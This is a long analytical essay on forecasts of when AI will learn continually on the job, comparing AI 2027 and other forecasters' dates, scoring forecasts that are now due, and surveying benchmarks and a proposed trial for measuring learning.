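| Work without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialising in the company's own projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| **Sum of the medians** | **42.5** | **32.6** | **74.6** |

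Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder was 2030, Jurkovic's was 2028 and FutureSearch's was 2033, after allowing for wars, regulation and other outside events. All three are later than March 2027, when the superhuman coder arrives in AI 2027.

### Where continual learning is hidden

Neither method has a parameter for continual learning. The gap for specialising in the company's own projects covers some of the local knowledge a new employee must learn, and it is one of the smallest in the table. Jurkovic gave it 0.4 months, or about 12 days, because he thought fine-tuning a model for a company's internal tasks wasn't difficult. But a model that is fine-tuned only once doesn't keep up with projects that change every month.

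FutureSearch came closer to addressing the problem when it explained why it estimated that AI would need 18.3 months to progress from work with ready-made feedback to work without it. It expected AI to need memory to balance dozens of colleagues' aims, many of which would be unstated and all of which could change. Lifland estimated only 6 months for the same progress because he thought an AI that could do long, difficult tasks with feedback would probably manage vaguer ones without much trouble.

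The gap for longer tasks also includes a lot of on-the-job learning. METR's human testers, who were new to its code, took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in it as people who knew it. Lifland and Jurkovic expected unfamiliarity to matter less on longer tasks, because there would be time to learn the code along the way. An AI that completes a six-month project must therefore learn about the project as it goes, whether it keeps the knowledge in its weights, its context or a file.

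So it matters whether extending the length of tasks AI can do gets easier or harder as the tasks get longer. Lifland told AXRP that going from a one-minute task to a five-minute one takes many new skills, while going from a 100-year task to a 500-year one takes few. By then an AI can already plan, notice its mistakes and change course. This is plausible if learning is also a general skill that carries over from short tasks. If models lack that skill, each doubling could be harder than the last, since longer projects require more learning. The 16 doublings would then take longer than the 73 months they would take at a constant rate.

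### Criticisms and corrections

One objection in *Comments on AI 2027* to forecasting by listing gaps is that people are bad at guessing what a task requires, so they discover more gaps once AI has crossed the first ones. The reply was that earlier benchmarks had been more obviously far from AGI, although people had once made this mistake about chess. On-the-job learning looks like one of these later gaps. It became Patel's main complaint two months after *AI 2027* came out, and the forecast could cover it only under the smaller headings or "anything else", to which Lifland gave 5.5 months.

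FutureSearch's later dates don't settle the question, because the main reasons for them are unrelated to how models learn. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch said it had added about a year to the forecasting model's result mainly because governments might intervene, companies might have setbacks, or laboratories might not give coding full priority.

The most serious errors Lifland has admitted concern AI's help with research. The original model assumed that if AI made researchers twice as productive, progress would be twice as fast. This ignored diminishing returns, which arise because researchers who work faster also use up the easy discoveries sooner. In May 2025, Lifland corrected this and made smaller changes in response to comments from Peter Johnson. His median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 under the time-horizon method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 under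 the gaps method.

Lifland and Jurkovic later found a coding error too. In one example, the program calculated that AI halfway to a superhuman coder made research 3.06 times as fast, but their intended formula gave 1.87. The error made the median forecast about nine months too early. Another critic, who writes as titotal, also prompted changes to the model, but Lifland rejected titotal's view that such forecasts have little value.

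These corrections bear indirectly on event A. If automated researchers are to invent efficient learning, anything that slows them down delays it as well.

### The later models

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project released a new model with an easier milestone, the "automated coder". An AI reaches it when the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The new model ties time horizons to "effective compute", which is training computation multiplied by improvements in algorithms and data. Lifland now thinks there is about a 90% chance that each doubling of the time horizon needs less effective compute than the last. The probability of accelerating growth in the old model was 45%.

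METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises this dependence. The AI Futures Project's model has 33 parameters, and changing only the one for acceleration can move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. If models learn poorly during long projects, that parameter would have to change, so an assumption about learning could account for much of the 21-year range.

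In the new model, OpenBrain also doesn't need customers, because the feedback loop runs entirely inside the company. In the simplest version Lifland described to AXRP, progress depends on two numbers, *M* and β. Each tenfold gain in software efficiency raises research effort by *M* factors of ten, because the AI gets better at choosing experiments. Each further tenfold gain requires accumulated research to grow by β factors of ten. If β is 1.5, for example, accumulated research has to grow about 32-fold. If *M* is 2, research effort grows 100-fold and the next gain comes sooner than the last. If *M* is 1, effort grows only tenfold and the next gain takes longer. An intelligence explosion therefore requires *M* to be greater than β.

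The group's dates first moved later and then earlier again.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI in 2028 | Superhuman coder in 2030, AGI in about 2031 |
| After the December 2025 model | Automated coder in late 2029, AGI in 2030 | Automated coder in 2032, AGI in 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 | Automated coder earlier by a similar amount |

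The April dates come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In its delayed second-quarter update, the project moved its dates slightly earlier again and estimated that AI was advancing at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. By November, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. According to the second-quarter update, the project's forecasts assume development goes as fast as the technology allows, so a slowdown of the kind Amodei has called for would not prove them wrong.

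The same update added two ways to forecast when the automated coder would arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up their programmers. Kokotajlo estimated the uplift at 2. He expected the amount above 1 to double every five months, and the automated coder to arrive when uplift reached 20. The amount above 1 would then have grown from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Starting from mid-2026, that gives spring 2028.

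The starting figure is uncertain. Anthropic's staff had reported an average uplift of 4 in April, but Kokotajlo suspected they were overestimating it. He treated 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly the lower bound. Starting there would more than double the wait, to about 44 months.

A forecast based on uplift implicitly accounts for continual learning. If programmers lose time because a model doesn't retain what it learned about their codebase the day before, that already lowers the measured uplift. The trend would mislead only if poor learning became a bigger obstacle as other weaknesses disappeared. A third forecaster at the project made a similar argument about AI models' alignment and judgement, and gave the automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030, while the forecasting model gave 70%.

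The update does not address continuous training directly. Its most relevant remark is about data, which the model assumes improves in proportion to algorithms. Lifland thinks that modelling data separately would probably lengthen his timelines "a bit", at least where developers can't fully rely on synthetic data. Because Patel has doubts about practice tasks, he would presumably expect a bigger delay.

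In another change to the forecasting model, a better algorithm now has no effect until the company has trained an AI model with it. This moves the forecasting model slightly away from Agent-2 and makes a very fast takeoff less likely. The idea came from research for the project's newest scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Lawfare describes that scenario as a policy recommendation for delaying superintelligence, so it isn't a rival forecast of how AI will learn.

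### A different picture of 2027

Patel's sketch of the end of 2027 is a better contrast with AI 2027, because its model also never stops learning but learns from customers.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself partly because further training in the laboratory is still so productive that the company has no particular need to sell the model yet. Patel's forecast would give a developer the opposite incentive, to release a model early and to as many people as possible, because a model that stayed in the laboratory would miss its main source of improvement.

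OpenBrain's approach has the advantage of speed. Copies of Agent-4 think about 50 times as fast as people, and they can practise in a simulated company at that speed. Customers still need as much time as before to read a report and notice its problems. If automated research accelerates as much as Kokotajlo and colleagues expect, customers' share of the training data could shrink just as AI was improving fastest. Event B would then be unlikely during the takeoff, unless models learned something from customers' work that they couldn't learn in any simulation.

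## Putting the forecasts on one scale and scoring those now due

Patel and Kokotajlo both picture a model in 2027 that never finishes training, but only Patel's version would satisfy event B. Other forecasts are just as hard to compare by date alone, because they are about different events. An empty cell in the table below means the forecaster didn't say.

| Forecaster | Date made | Event | Threshold | Median or range | Do saved notes count? |
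|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver and Sutton | April 2025 | Close to B | Experience becomes the main source of improvement | | Yes, by implication |
| Patel | June 2025 | A | AI learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person | 2032 | |
| Kokotajlo | June 2025 | A | Same as Patel's | End of 2028 | |
| Greenblatt | June 2025 | Other | "Things going crazy" | About 2032 | |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | Other | Agents can work as employees or interns | About 2035 | |
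| Sutskever | November 2025 | A | AI learns as well as a person and becomes superhuman as a result | 2030–2045 | |
| Patel | December 2025 | A | Human-level continual learning | 2030–2036 | |
| Douglas | By early 2026 | Unclear | Continual learning solved "in a satisfying way" | 2026 | |
| Amodei | February 2026 | A | AI video editor matches a human one after six months | 2027–2029 | Yes, by implication |
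| Amodei | February 2026 | Other | "Country of geniuses in a data center" | 2027–2028 | |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Other | Company would rather lose its software engineers than its coding AI | Mid-2028 | |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | Other | AI beats top-tenth professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 | |
| Manifold traders | May 2026 | Other | A top-ten model updates its own weights automatically | 57% chance by end of 2027 | No |
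| Patel | June 2026 | B | Models improve mainly through deployment | End of 2027 (a sketch) | No, by implication |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | Other, implies A | AGI | 2028–2029 | |
| Patel | November 2026 | Other, implies A | AI at least matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 | |

Nobody in the table gives a probability for event B, so none of the forecasts of it could lose a bet.

Forecasters change their minds, so a fair score has to use what each one believed on a particular date.

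### Turning "one to two years" into probabilities

Several of the ranges in the table have no probability. One comes from Amodei's February 2026 interview with Patel, where he said "we could have" a country of geniuses in one to two years (quoted by Fortune, 2026). In the same interview, he put the chance of this happening within ten years at 90%.

To convert the remark, a reader first needs a shape for the distribution. Patel wrote in his June 2025 post for the Dwarkesh Podcast that AGI timelines are "very lognormal". In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so taking twice as long as the median is as likely as taking half as long. The chance that the event has happened after *t* years is:

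> P(*t*) = Φ( ln(*t* / *m*) / σ )

Here *m* is the median wait, σ sets how spread out the possible waits are, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value.

The result depends on how Amodei's range is read. Suppose he meant a 50% chance within two years, so that *m* is 2. On a bell curve, 90% of cases lie below a point 1.28 standard deviations above the middle, so his 90% chance within ten years gives σ = ln(10/2)/1.28, or about 1.26. The end of 2028 is 2.88 years after the interview, and ln(2.88/2)/1.26 is 0.29, which corresponds to a 61% chance.

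Other readings of the same words give very different results. The first two rows below split the remaining probability equally between earlier and later dates.

| What "one to two years" might mean | Median | Chance by end of 2028 | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of falling in the range | July 2027 | Over 99% | Almost 100% |
| 50% chance of falling in the range | July 2027 | 92% | Almost 100% |
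| 50% chance by the end of the range | February 2028 | 61% | 90% |
| 25% chance by the end of the range | August 2029 | 41% | 90% |

The first two rows can be reconciled with Amodei's 90% if the other 10% covers only cases where nothing arrives within the decade. The chances by the end of 2028 are then about 90% and 83%. Amodei attributed half of the remaining 10% to the risk of upheavals such as an invasion of Taiwan, and the other half to doubt about work that is hard to check.

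The third row is probably the best guess, because Amodei called his similar estimate for the video editor a 50/50 hunch. But it fits his forecast badly in the first year, when it gives a 29% chance that the geniuses arrive, because his range began at one year. The fourth row is based on reading "could" literally, as a statement about what is possible.

The estimated chance depends less on the shape of the curve than on how the forecast is interpreted. If the event had the same chance of happening in every month, and a 50% chance of happening within two years, the chance by the end of 2028 would be 63% instead of 61%. Different interpretations give chances from 41% to over 99%. A forecaster could remove most of this uncertainty by giving probabilities for two dates.

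### Different dates or different events

Douglas's forecast of 2026 and Patel's December range of 2030 to 2036 may refer to different levels of continual learning. Patel also expected AI laboratories to release a partial version in 2026. If a laboratory released an assistant that learned its users' habits but couldn't learn their jobs, Douglas might consider his forecast met, and Patel would have been right too. They may also disagree about the dates, but we can't tell from their statements.

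Patel's 2032 and Kokotajlo's 2028, by contrast, were dates for the same event. Kokotajlo called learning on the job their "only serious disagreement". Patel had also given a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would do his small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices, which Kokotajlo thought roughly matched his own date for a superhuman coder.

In December Kokotajlo put numbers on his argument that automated research would speed up the search for a method. He argued that if continual learning is 10 to 20 years away at the current pace, and AI can do almost all coding and help to analyse experiments within a few years, the 5 to 15 years then remaining might shrink to between one and three. In June 2025 he and Patel would have taken opposite sides of a bet on event A happening by the end of 2030, with Kokotajlo above 50% and Patel below. Patel would probably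 not bet against it now, given what he predicted in November 2026.

Forecasts with the same date can also be about different events. Greenblatt, like Patel, said 2032, but for "things going crazy". He expects AI to fully automate AI research before it learns at work as efficiently as the best people do, so his date for a strict version of event A could be later than Patel's.

Manifold has two questions on weight-based learning with the same deadline in their criteria but different years in their titles. The one with "by 2027" in its title stood at 25% in March 2026, and the one with "by 2028" stood at 57% in May. Some of the gap may reflect news in between or the small number of traders, three on one question and twelve on the other. The most likely explanation is that traders on the first question were betting on the deadline in its title.

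### Predictions about 2026

As of December 5, 2026, forecasts for the year have almost four weeks left to come true, so the verdicts on them are provisional.

Douglas's prediction has no criterion, so the verdict depends on which one a judge chooses. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, gave a strict one for human-level learning. He told the publication Transformer that a system would have to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was solving, and take in new information without overwriting the old. No public system is known to do all this in ordinary work. In November, Patel still couldn't use GPT-6 as his video editor.

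*An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) has since reported that an open model with 27 billion weights examined its own failures in mathematics. The model found an internal pattern that separated its finished answers from those that ran out of space, and weakened that pattern in its weights. Its accuracy rose by 6.6 points on 490 problems it had not seen. The result is striking, but repairing a fault on questions with graded answers is a much narrower task than learning a job.

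Douglas's prediction cannot be settled as worded. Judging by public evidence, it has so far failed Liu's standard. But Douglas predicted a solution, not a release, and Anthropic could have a solution it hasn't announced. Under a looser standard that requires only better memory, the prediction may already have come true.

Patel's prediction of a release is easier to judge because it has two conditions: a laboratory must call its product continual learning, and the product must be real progress. Cursor's updates to Composer every five hours meet the second condition, but Cursor calls them "real-time RL", and Patel seems to have had the largest laboratories in mind. S&P Global noted in February that most deployed systems don't change their weights in use, and no large laboratory appears to have released a product under the name since then. The prediction is provisionally a miss, though Patel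 came closer on the progress than on the name.

Manifold's question on a "major breakthrough" in continual learning before 2027 stood at 40% in October 2025 and should probably resolve NO. The breakthrough must be conceptual, apply to general language models and be widely accepted. Google's Nested Learning was an early candidate, but Liu told Transformer that it was "not a breakthrough" and probably just made models forget a little less. Its lead author, Ali Behrouz, doubted that it was enough on its own. The largest model built with it had 1.3 billion weights. But the criteria are loose enough that the question's creator could still count a later result and resolve it YES.

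The Manifold question with "by 2027" in its title cannot be settled until its creator chooses between the title and the text. If the creator goes by the title, the answer is probably NO. Composer might meet the condition on automatic updates, but the question also requires a top-ten rank on LMArena.

### *AI 2027* and the pace of updates

*AI 2027* predicted that by late 2025 models would be "frequently updated" with additional data or partial retraining. Its entry for late 2026 adds little about training, except that OpenBrain releases a cheaper model that customers can fine-tune more easily. The prediction of easier fine-tuning can't be scored without a measure of ease.

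AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) counted the prediction about frequent updates as correct because companies had begun to release models more often, and because OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were probably continuations of the same base model. The shared base model was a guess by outsiders that OpenAI had not confirmed.

A reader who commented on the grading would have given the line a B or B−, because nobody had defined "frequently". The reader took it to mean training every day or week on the latest text from the internet. The reader also put the gap between two versions of Anthropic's Claude, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, at two months and 12 days.

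Kokotajlo has since described the prediction more precisely, but not always in the same way. In June 2025 he said that *AI 2027* showed extra fine-tuning every week and eventually every day, with a growing share of "on-the-job real world data". In December he described updates every month or every week until early 2027. The scenario gives no interval before January 2027 and doesn't mention customers' data. It seems fairer to score what he and his colleagues published, because a forecaster could later add only details that had come true.

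On that basis, the prediction is correct if "frequently" just means more often than before. If it means monthly or weekly, Cursor easily meets that standard, but the prediction was about the leading developer. The two Claude releases were too far apart to meet it, though Anthropic may update the models it uses internally far more often than it releases them, so outsiders can't tell whether the prediction is correct in this stricter sense.

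Agent-2's daily updates aren't due until January 2027. The AI Futures Project estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the 21 months from publication to January 2027 would become 32, and daily updates would begin in December 2027. If the pace is 70% to 90%, as the project estimated later in 2026, they would begin between March and October 2027. These dates are rough because the estimates are based on measures like test scores and revenue, not on how companies train their models.

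### Scoring probabilities

The Brier score takes into account how confident the forecaster was, which a verdict of right or wrong does not. For each question, the scorer subtracts the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) from the forecast probability and squares the result, then averages the squares over all the questions. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The 40% forecast on Manifold's breakthrough question scores 0.40², or 0.16, if the question resolves NO, and (0.40 − 1)², or 0.36, if it resolves YES.

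The rule gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Someone who believes that an event has a 70% chance can expect a penalty of 0.21 by saying so, compared with 0.25 by saying 50%. Saying 100% would give an expected penalty of 0.30, because the forecaster would lose a full point in the 30% of cases where the event doesn't happen.

The Brier score requires a numerical probability, so it can't score forecasts made only in words. Patel wrote that laboratories would "probably" release continual learning in 2026. If none does, his penalty would be 0.36 if "probably" meant 60% and 0.81 if it meant 90%. Douglas gave no probability at all.

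Even with good numerical forecasts, it takes many scored questions to tell who forecasts well. If a set of unrelated events each have a 70% chance of happening, a careful forecaster might say 70% every time and an overconfident one 90%. After three questions, the overconfident forecaster has a 34% chance of having the better Brier score, which happens only if all three events occur. After 69 questions, that chance falls to about 3%.

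Few people in AI have a record that long. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if each partial hit counts as half. The AI Futures Project's 65% also depends on the scoring method. It is an average over categories of prediction, and an average over individual predictions would have been 75%.

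A forecast's score can also depend on who grades it. Amodei once predicted that AI would write 90% of the lines of code within three to six months. He told Patel that this had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic. A judge who took the prediction to cover the whole software industry might have marked it wrong.

The outcomes of forecasts about continual learning are also linked, so four of them provide much less evidence than four unrelated forecasts would. For example, if a laboratory had released a model in 2026 that learned well from use, Douglas, Patel and the Manifold traders who bet on YES would all have looked better.

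Patel and Kokotajlo used the same definition of event A, but the Brier score can't separate their 50% forecasts. A 50% forecast always scores 0.25, so Kokotajlo will get 0.25 for the end of 2028 and Patel will get 0.25 for 2032, whether or not AI can learn a job by then. The score could separate them only if both gave a probability for the same date.

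## Signs that would confirm or refute the forecasts

Most of these forecasts are for dates years away, but new evidence can make them more or less likely in the meantime. The most direct evidence on event A comes from tests of whether an AI system improves as it works through a series of related tasks. Event B is harder to observe, because outsiders have to infer what went into a model from what companies publish and how their customers behave.

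### Tests that use a series of tasks

*StreamBench* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this kind. It gave an agent the questions from seven existing datasets one at a time, in random order. After each answer, the only feedback was whether it was right. In the medical dataset, the agent chose among 49 diagnoses for each of 1,764 patients.

| What the agent could look up | Correct diagnoses |
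|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.9% |
| Similar earlier cases, including its mistakes | 54.0% |
| Similar cases it had diagnosed correctly | 70.6% |
| Cases that any of three models had diagnosed correctly | 83.5% |

The agents learned far more when they discarded their mistakes. Sharing among the agents helped further, which fits Greenblatt's view that AI can make up for slow learning by passing each lesson to every copy. But the three models had different strengths, and copies of one model might learn less from each other. All three were inexpensive models from early 2024.

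*LifelongAgentBench* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks that share skills, such as 500 database tasks that draw on 22 skills. A Llama model with 8 billion weights succeeded on 19% of the database tasks with no examples, 41% when shown its latest success and 78% when shown its last 64. Since a single example more than doubled the score, part of the gain probably came from seeing what an acceptable answer looked like. On operating-system tasks, the score rose from 43% to 50% with four examples but fell to 42% with 32, so extra experience can also lower the score.

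Both tests use fairly ordinary material, as does *Evo-Memory* (2025), which makes its series partly from well-known science and mathematics exams. A model's training already covers much of this subject matter, so a rising score may mean only that the model has become better at using what it learned in training. A new employee has to learn things that no exam covers, such as which supplier always delivers late.

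Employees also have to manage without quick feedback on everything they do. *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that wrote down lessons from earlier tasks, which raised its success rate from 48.3% to about 56%. When the agent had to judge for itself whether it had succeeded, it was right 70% of the time, and its success rate fell to 51.2%, erasing more than 60% of the gain.

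### Separating learning from ability

A rising score is weak evidence of learning if the later tasks happen to be easier. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore ran each system twice on the same tasks, once with its memory and once with the memory wiped before every task. They measured what the memory added as a share of what it could have added:

> gain = (score with memory − score without memory) / (maximum score − score without memory)

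The draft question on event A uses almost the same measure.

In one of the six sets of tasks, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic labels. The database stores the prices of electronics in cents and other prices in dollars, and nobody tells the agent this. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and gets a higher score for needing fewer. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

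The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in its context, had an average gain of 25.4%. A GPT-5.4 system that kept a carefully edited playbook had a gain of 8.6% at about twice the cost. Agents often persisted in early mistakes even after learning that their answers were wrong. They learned almost nothing from a set of epidemiological studies in which misleading correlations hid the real pattern. These models date from early 2026, so current ones may do better.

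ByteDance's *EdgeBench* (2026) addresses another rival explanation, luck, since an agent that works longer has more chances to stumble on a good answer. On 17 long tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 in one continuous 12-hour run, but 36.1 when it made six separate two-hour attempts and kept the best result. The 6.9-point difference is due to experience.

The averages over all 134 tasks follow a smooth curve:

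> S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here S(t) is the best score so far after *t* hours, S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time the agent takes to get halfway there, and β sets how steep the climb is. Opus 4.8 reached 39.0 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after twelve. A curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest to within a point. The longest runs lasted 72 hours and each involved a single task, so they don't show that an agent's first week at work can predict six months in the same way. The curve also can't show forgetting, because a best score never falls.

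*EdgeBench* also measured how much newer models' scores rise in two hours on 18 tasks where all the models start from similar scores. This gain has doubled about every three months since September 2025. It can't keep doubling for long on a scale that ends at 100, but it is one of the better signs of event A. It is weak evidence for event B, because the models' weights stay fixed while they work, so whatever made them faster learners happened before release.

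A more precise control is to erase an agent's experience partway through a job, as *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) describes for AI research tasks. The researchers stopped each run near the middle, kept the agent's current solution, and compared its next attempt with and without the memory of how it had reached that solution. The memory usually helped, especially with weaker models, but sometimes it made the agent stick to a wrong conclusion. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) examines whether experience also carries over from one research project to the next. If it does, that would strengthen Kokotajlo's argument that automated researchers will invent better learning methods.

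### Comparisons with people

Event A is about AI learning as well as a person does, but few tests include people. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) had agents and college students play the same 20 text games, with hidden and often absurd rules. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Each player had five or ten attempts. The learning gain in this table is the average score in the last two or three attempts minus the average in the first two or three.

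| Player | Learning gain | Best score reached |
|---|---|---|
| Average student | 10.4 | 43.6 |
| Best student in each game | 21.6 | 84.3 |
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 27.1 | 81.8 |

The agent learned more than twice as much as the average student, who is more like an employer's typical new hire than the top students are. Li and colleagues emphasise that the top students reached higher scores than any agent, but those were the best of 21 to 30 players, chosen separately for each game after the results were in. The agent's gain doesn't seem to come from easier games towards the end, because Opus 5's scores went down slightly in a simpler set-up that kept no memory between attempts. Unlike the students, though, the agents could write programs.

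The games also reward every player promptly and by fixed rules. People in an office have to adjust to colleagues who are adjusting to them. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026), groups of people got steadily better at a game that required coordinating with unseen partners. Groups of language models generally did not improve over ten games and sometimes got worse.

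Some agents also learn more slowly when their surroundings change. When Li and colleagues changed the characters and layouts but kept the rules the same, Claude Sonnet 5's improvement per attempt fell from 4.9 points to 2.2, while Opus 5's fell only from 4.1 to 3.5.

### Closer to office work

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has the most realistic tasks. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 jobs, each with five assignments that build on one another. In one job, a chip engineer first lists the bug fixes missing from an old processor design, then diagnoses one of the bugs, adapts the fixes, gets them through a security review and writes a notice for customers. Claude Code with Opus 5 did best. Even with feedback and a second try at each assignment, it completed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 28 of 120 jobs.

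The marking is very strict, so this result is weaker evidence of poor learning than it sounds. An assignment passes only if it meets every item on a checklist, and the lists average 27 items. An agent with an independent 97% chance of meeting each item would pass just 44% of the time. An agent that fails one assignment also fails all the later ones. Opus 5 passed the second assignment in 66% of the jobs in which it got that far, and the equivalent figures for the third, fourth and fifth were 69%, 85% and 70%. These results don't show how much the agent learned, because there was no comparison with the same agent after its memory was wiped. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that such a comparison is still needed.

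*The Agent's First Day* (2026) measures an agent's success day by day in a simulated workplace. This test is closer to a real job than a set of exam questions is.

### Notes or weights

Most of these tests let agents keep notes but don't change their weights. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) compares agents that keep notes with agents whose weights change. The agents solved puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one grid into another. Over 200 rounds, 25 kinds of puzzle recurred with new grids. Each wrong answer and each worked example an agent asked for added to its penalty. Afterwards the researchers froze each agent and tested it on the same kinds of puzzle and on 100 new kinds. The table shows how much lower each agent's penalty was than it would have been with its memory wiped.

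| Model and what it kept | Saving on familiar kinds | Saving on new kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, its own notes | −1% | −1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, notes and expert advice on what to save | 74% | 7% (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-9B, changed weights | 57% | 29% |

Good notes worked well when a puzzle came up again, but only changing the model's weights clearly helped with new kinds of puzzles. Even notes written by GPT-6 Luna, a more capable model, didn't measurably help with new kinds. The result supports Patel's claim that an AI that can only leave itself notes will miss part of what a person learns.

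Qwen learned by imitating GLM, a stronger model that had expert advice, so not all of its knowledge came from its own experience. Part of its improvement also came from learning to use the software around it. Before training, Qwen solved only 18 of the 100 new puzzles with that software and 31 without it. After training it solved about 50, more than it had without the software, so it had also learned something about the puzzles.

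Some of the failures with notes occurred because the model wasn't shown the right note. GLM wrote down a rule for every kind of puzzle, but the software showed it only six notes at a time, and the right one was among them on 40 of 154 occasions. Developers can fix that without any advance in how models learn.

Here is what the main tests leave out:

| Test | Experience in one run | Main omissions |
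|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 750 to 2,147 questions | Local knowledge, unclear feedback |
| Zheng and colleagues | 396 to 500 tasks | Colleagues, changing goals |
| *Evo-Memory* | A series of exam questions or other standard tasks | Knowledge found only in one workplace |
| Asawa and colleagues | Tens of tasks | Months of work, changes to the weights |
| *EdgeBench* | 12 to 72 hours on one task | New assignments, forgetting |
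| Li and colleagues | 5 or 10 attempts at a game | Late or ambiguous feedback |
| *Continual Learning Exam* | 120 jobs of five assignments | A control with its memory wiped |
| Lenton and colleagues | 200 puzzles | Office work, comparison with people |

None of them involves months of real work or the kind of tacit feedback that an employee picks up from a colleague's silence.

### Field studies

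*Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing* (2026) comes closest to a long trial. AI agents tailored a company's marketing messages while a control group of customers got the usual treatment. Human marketers guided the agents at first and then left them alone for seven months. The agents' advantage grew during the first phase, held steady for about four months and then declined. The study interprets the steady period as evidence that the agents could learn and adapt by themselves. It could equally mean that they had stopped learning and their earlier choices went out of date only slowly. A second set of agents with learning switched off would have shown which explanation was right.

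Companies have little reason to keep a control group once a product seems to work. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment at Alibaba with 647 customer-service workers, 302 of whom supervised an AI agent. The experiment covered 680,676 chats but lasted only 17 days in August 2024. The day after it ended, Alibaba began giving the system to everyone.

Even when an agent stays in one job for months, its developers usually keep changing it. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) follows Zara, an AI agent that conducts tens of thousands of job interviews a week for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March 26 and August 31, 2026, its developers made 27 groups of changes to the code, or about one every six days. If Zara's interviews improved over that time, the code changes would explain the improvement as well as experience would.

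An agent may seem better after six months only because its users have learned how to ask it for what they need. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reports on two days of trials at a company. By the second day, work done with the agent had moved closer in code quality and readability to work done without it. The developers' inexperience with agents had been a major factor in the gap.

### A six-month trial

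A better experiment would run the trial in the draft question on event A, which compares new employees with AI agents, inside one firm for six months. The firm would keep the model and the software around it unchanged, and both groups could read the same files and messages. A third group would be identical agents whose memory the organisers wipe every night.

The wiped agents are the most important part of the design. If they improve too, the cause can't be their own experience. The assignments may have become easier, the firm's documents may have got better, or the staff may have learned to write clearer requests. As in the draft question, newly recruited people would be the control for the human group. Here are some invented results, out of 100:

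| Group | Month 1 | Month 6 | Month 6 without the experience | Points learned | Share of available points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New employees | 50 | 74 | 58 (new recruits) | 16 | 38% |
| AI agents | 62 | 78 | 70 (wiped agents) | 8 | 27% |

The agents do better work than the people throughout, and their scores rise by 16 points, but half of that rise doesn't come from what they remember. The agents learn a smaller share of what they have left to learn than the people do, so this result would count against event A even though many employers would choose the agents.

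Wiping an agent's memory is hard because, after a few months, its experience is also in the spreadsheets it has built and the instructions it has written for colleagues. The organisers could copy the approach in *Beyond Final Scores*. Once a month they would make two copies of the experienced agent, leave the shared files as they are, erase one copy's private notes and any changes to its weights, and give both the same new work. Comparing the two copies would measure what the agent has learned and kept in its own memory. Comparing the experienced agent with one that has only the files from the first day would measure everything it has learned.

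The wiped agents also can't deal with real customers, who would notice that an agent had forgotten them overnight. The agents would have to work on copies of the assignments and send their answers only to the graders. This makes the control less realistic, because nobody replies to them. That would be acceptable for jobs that consist mostly of working with documents, but not for sales.

The organisers could test for tacit knowledge by asking long-serving employees beforehand to list the firm's unwritten rules, then including situations where those rules matter in the sixth month's assignments. Auditors would also check a sample of the work and keep the results secret from both groups, which would show whether anyone can learn from mistakes that nobody points out. The firm could change an important procedure in the fourth month, as Asawa and colleagues changed their database, to see who keeps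 following the old one.

The trial would have to be fairly large. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a trial with two groups of 30 would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points. Detecting a difference of 4 points would take nearly 100 in each group. Agents are easy to copy, so the number of people is the main constraint.

The organisers would also have to decide whether the new employees may use AI. Quartz reported on an earlier study in which an AI tool helped newer customer-service workers gain experience faster. If such tools were banned, the human group would learn more slowly than real employees do. Allowing them would pit AI alone against people with AI help, which is a harder test than most forecasters seem to have in mind. Ideally, the test would include one group of employees with AI tools and one without.

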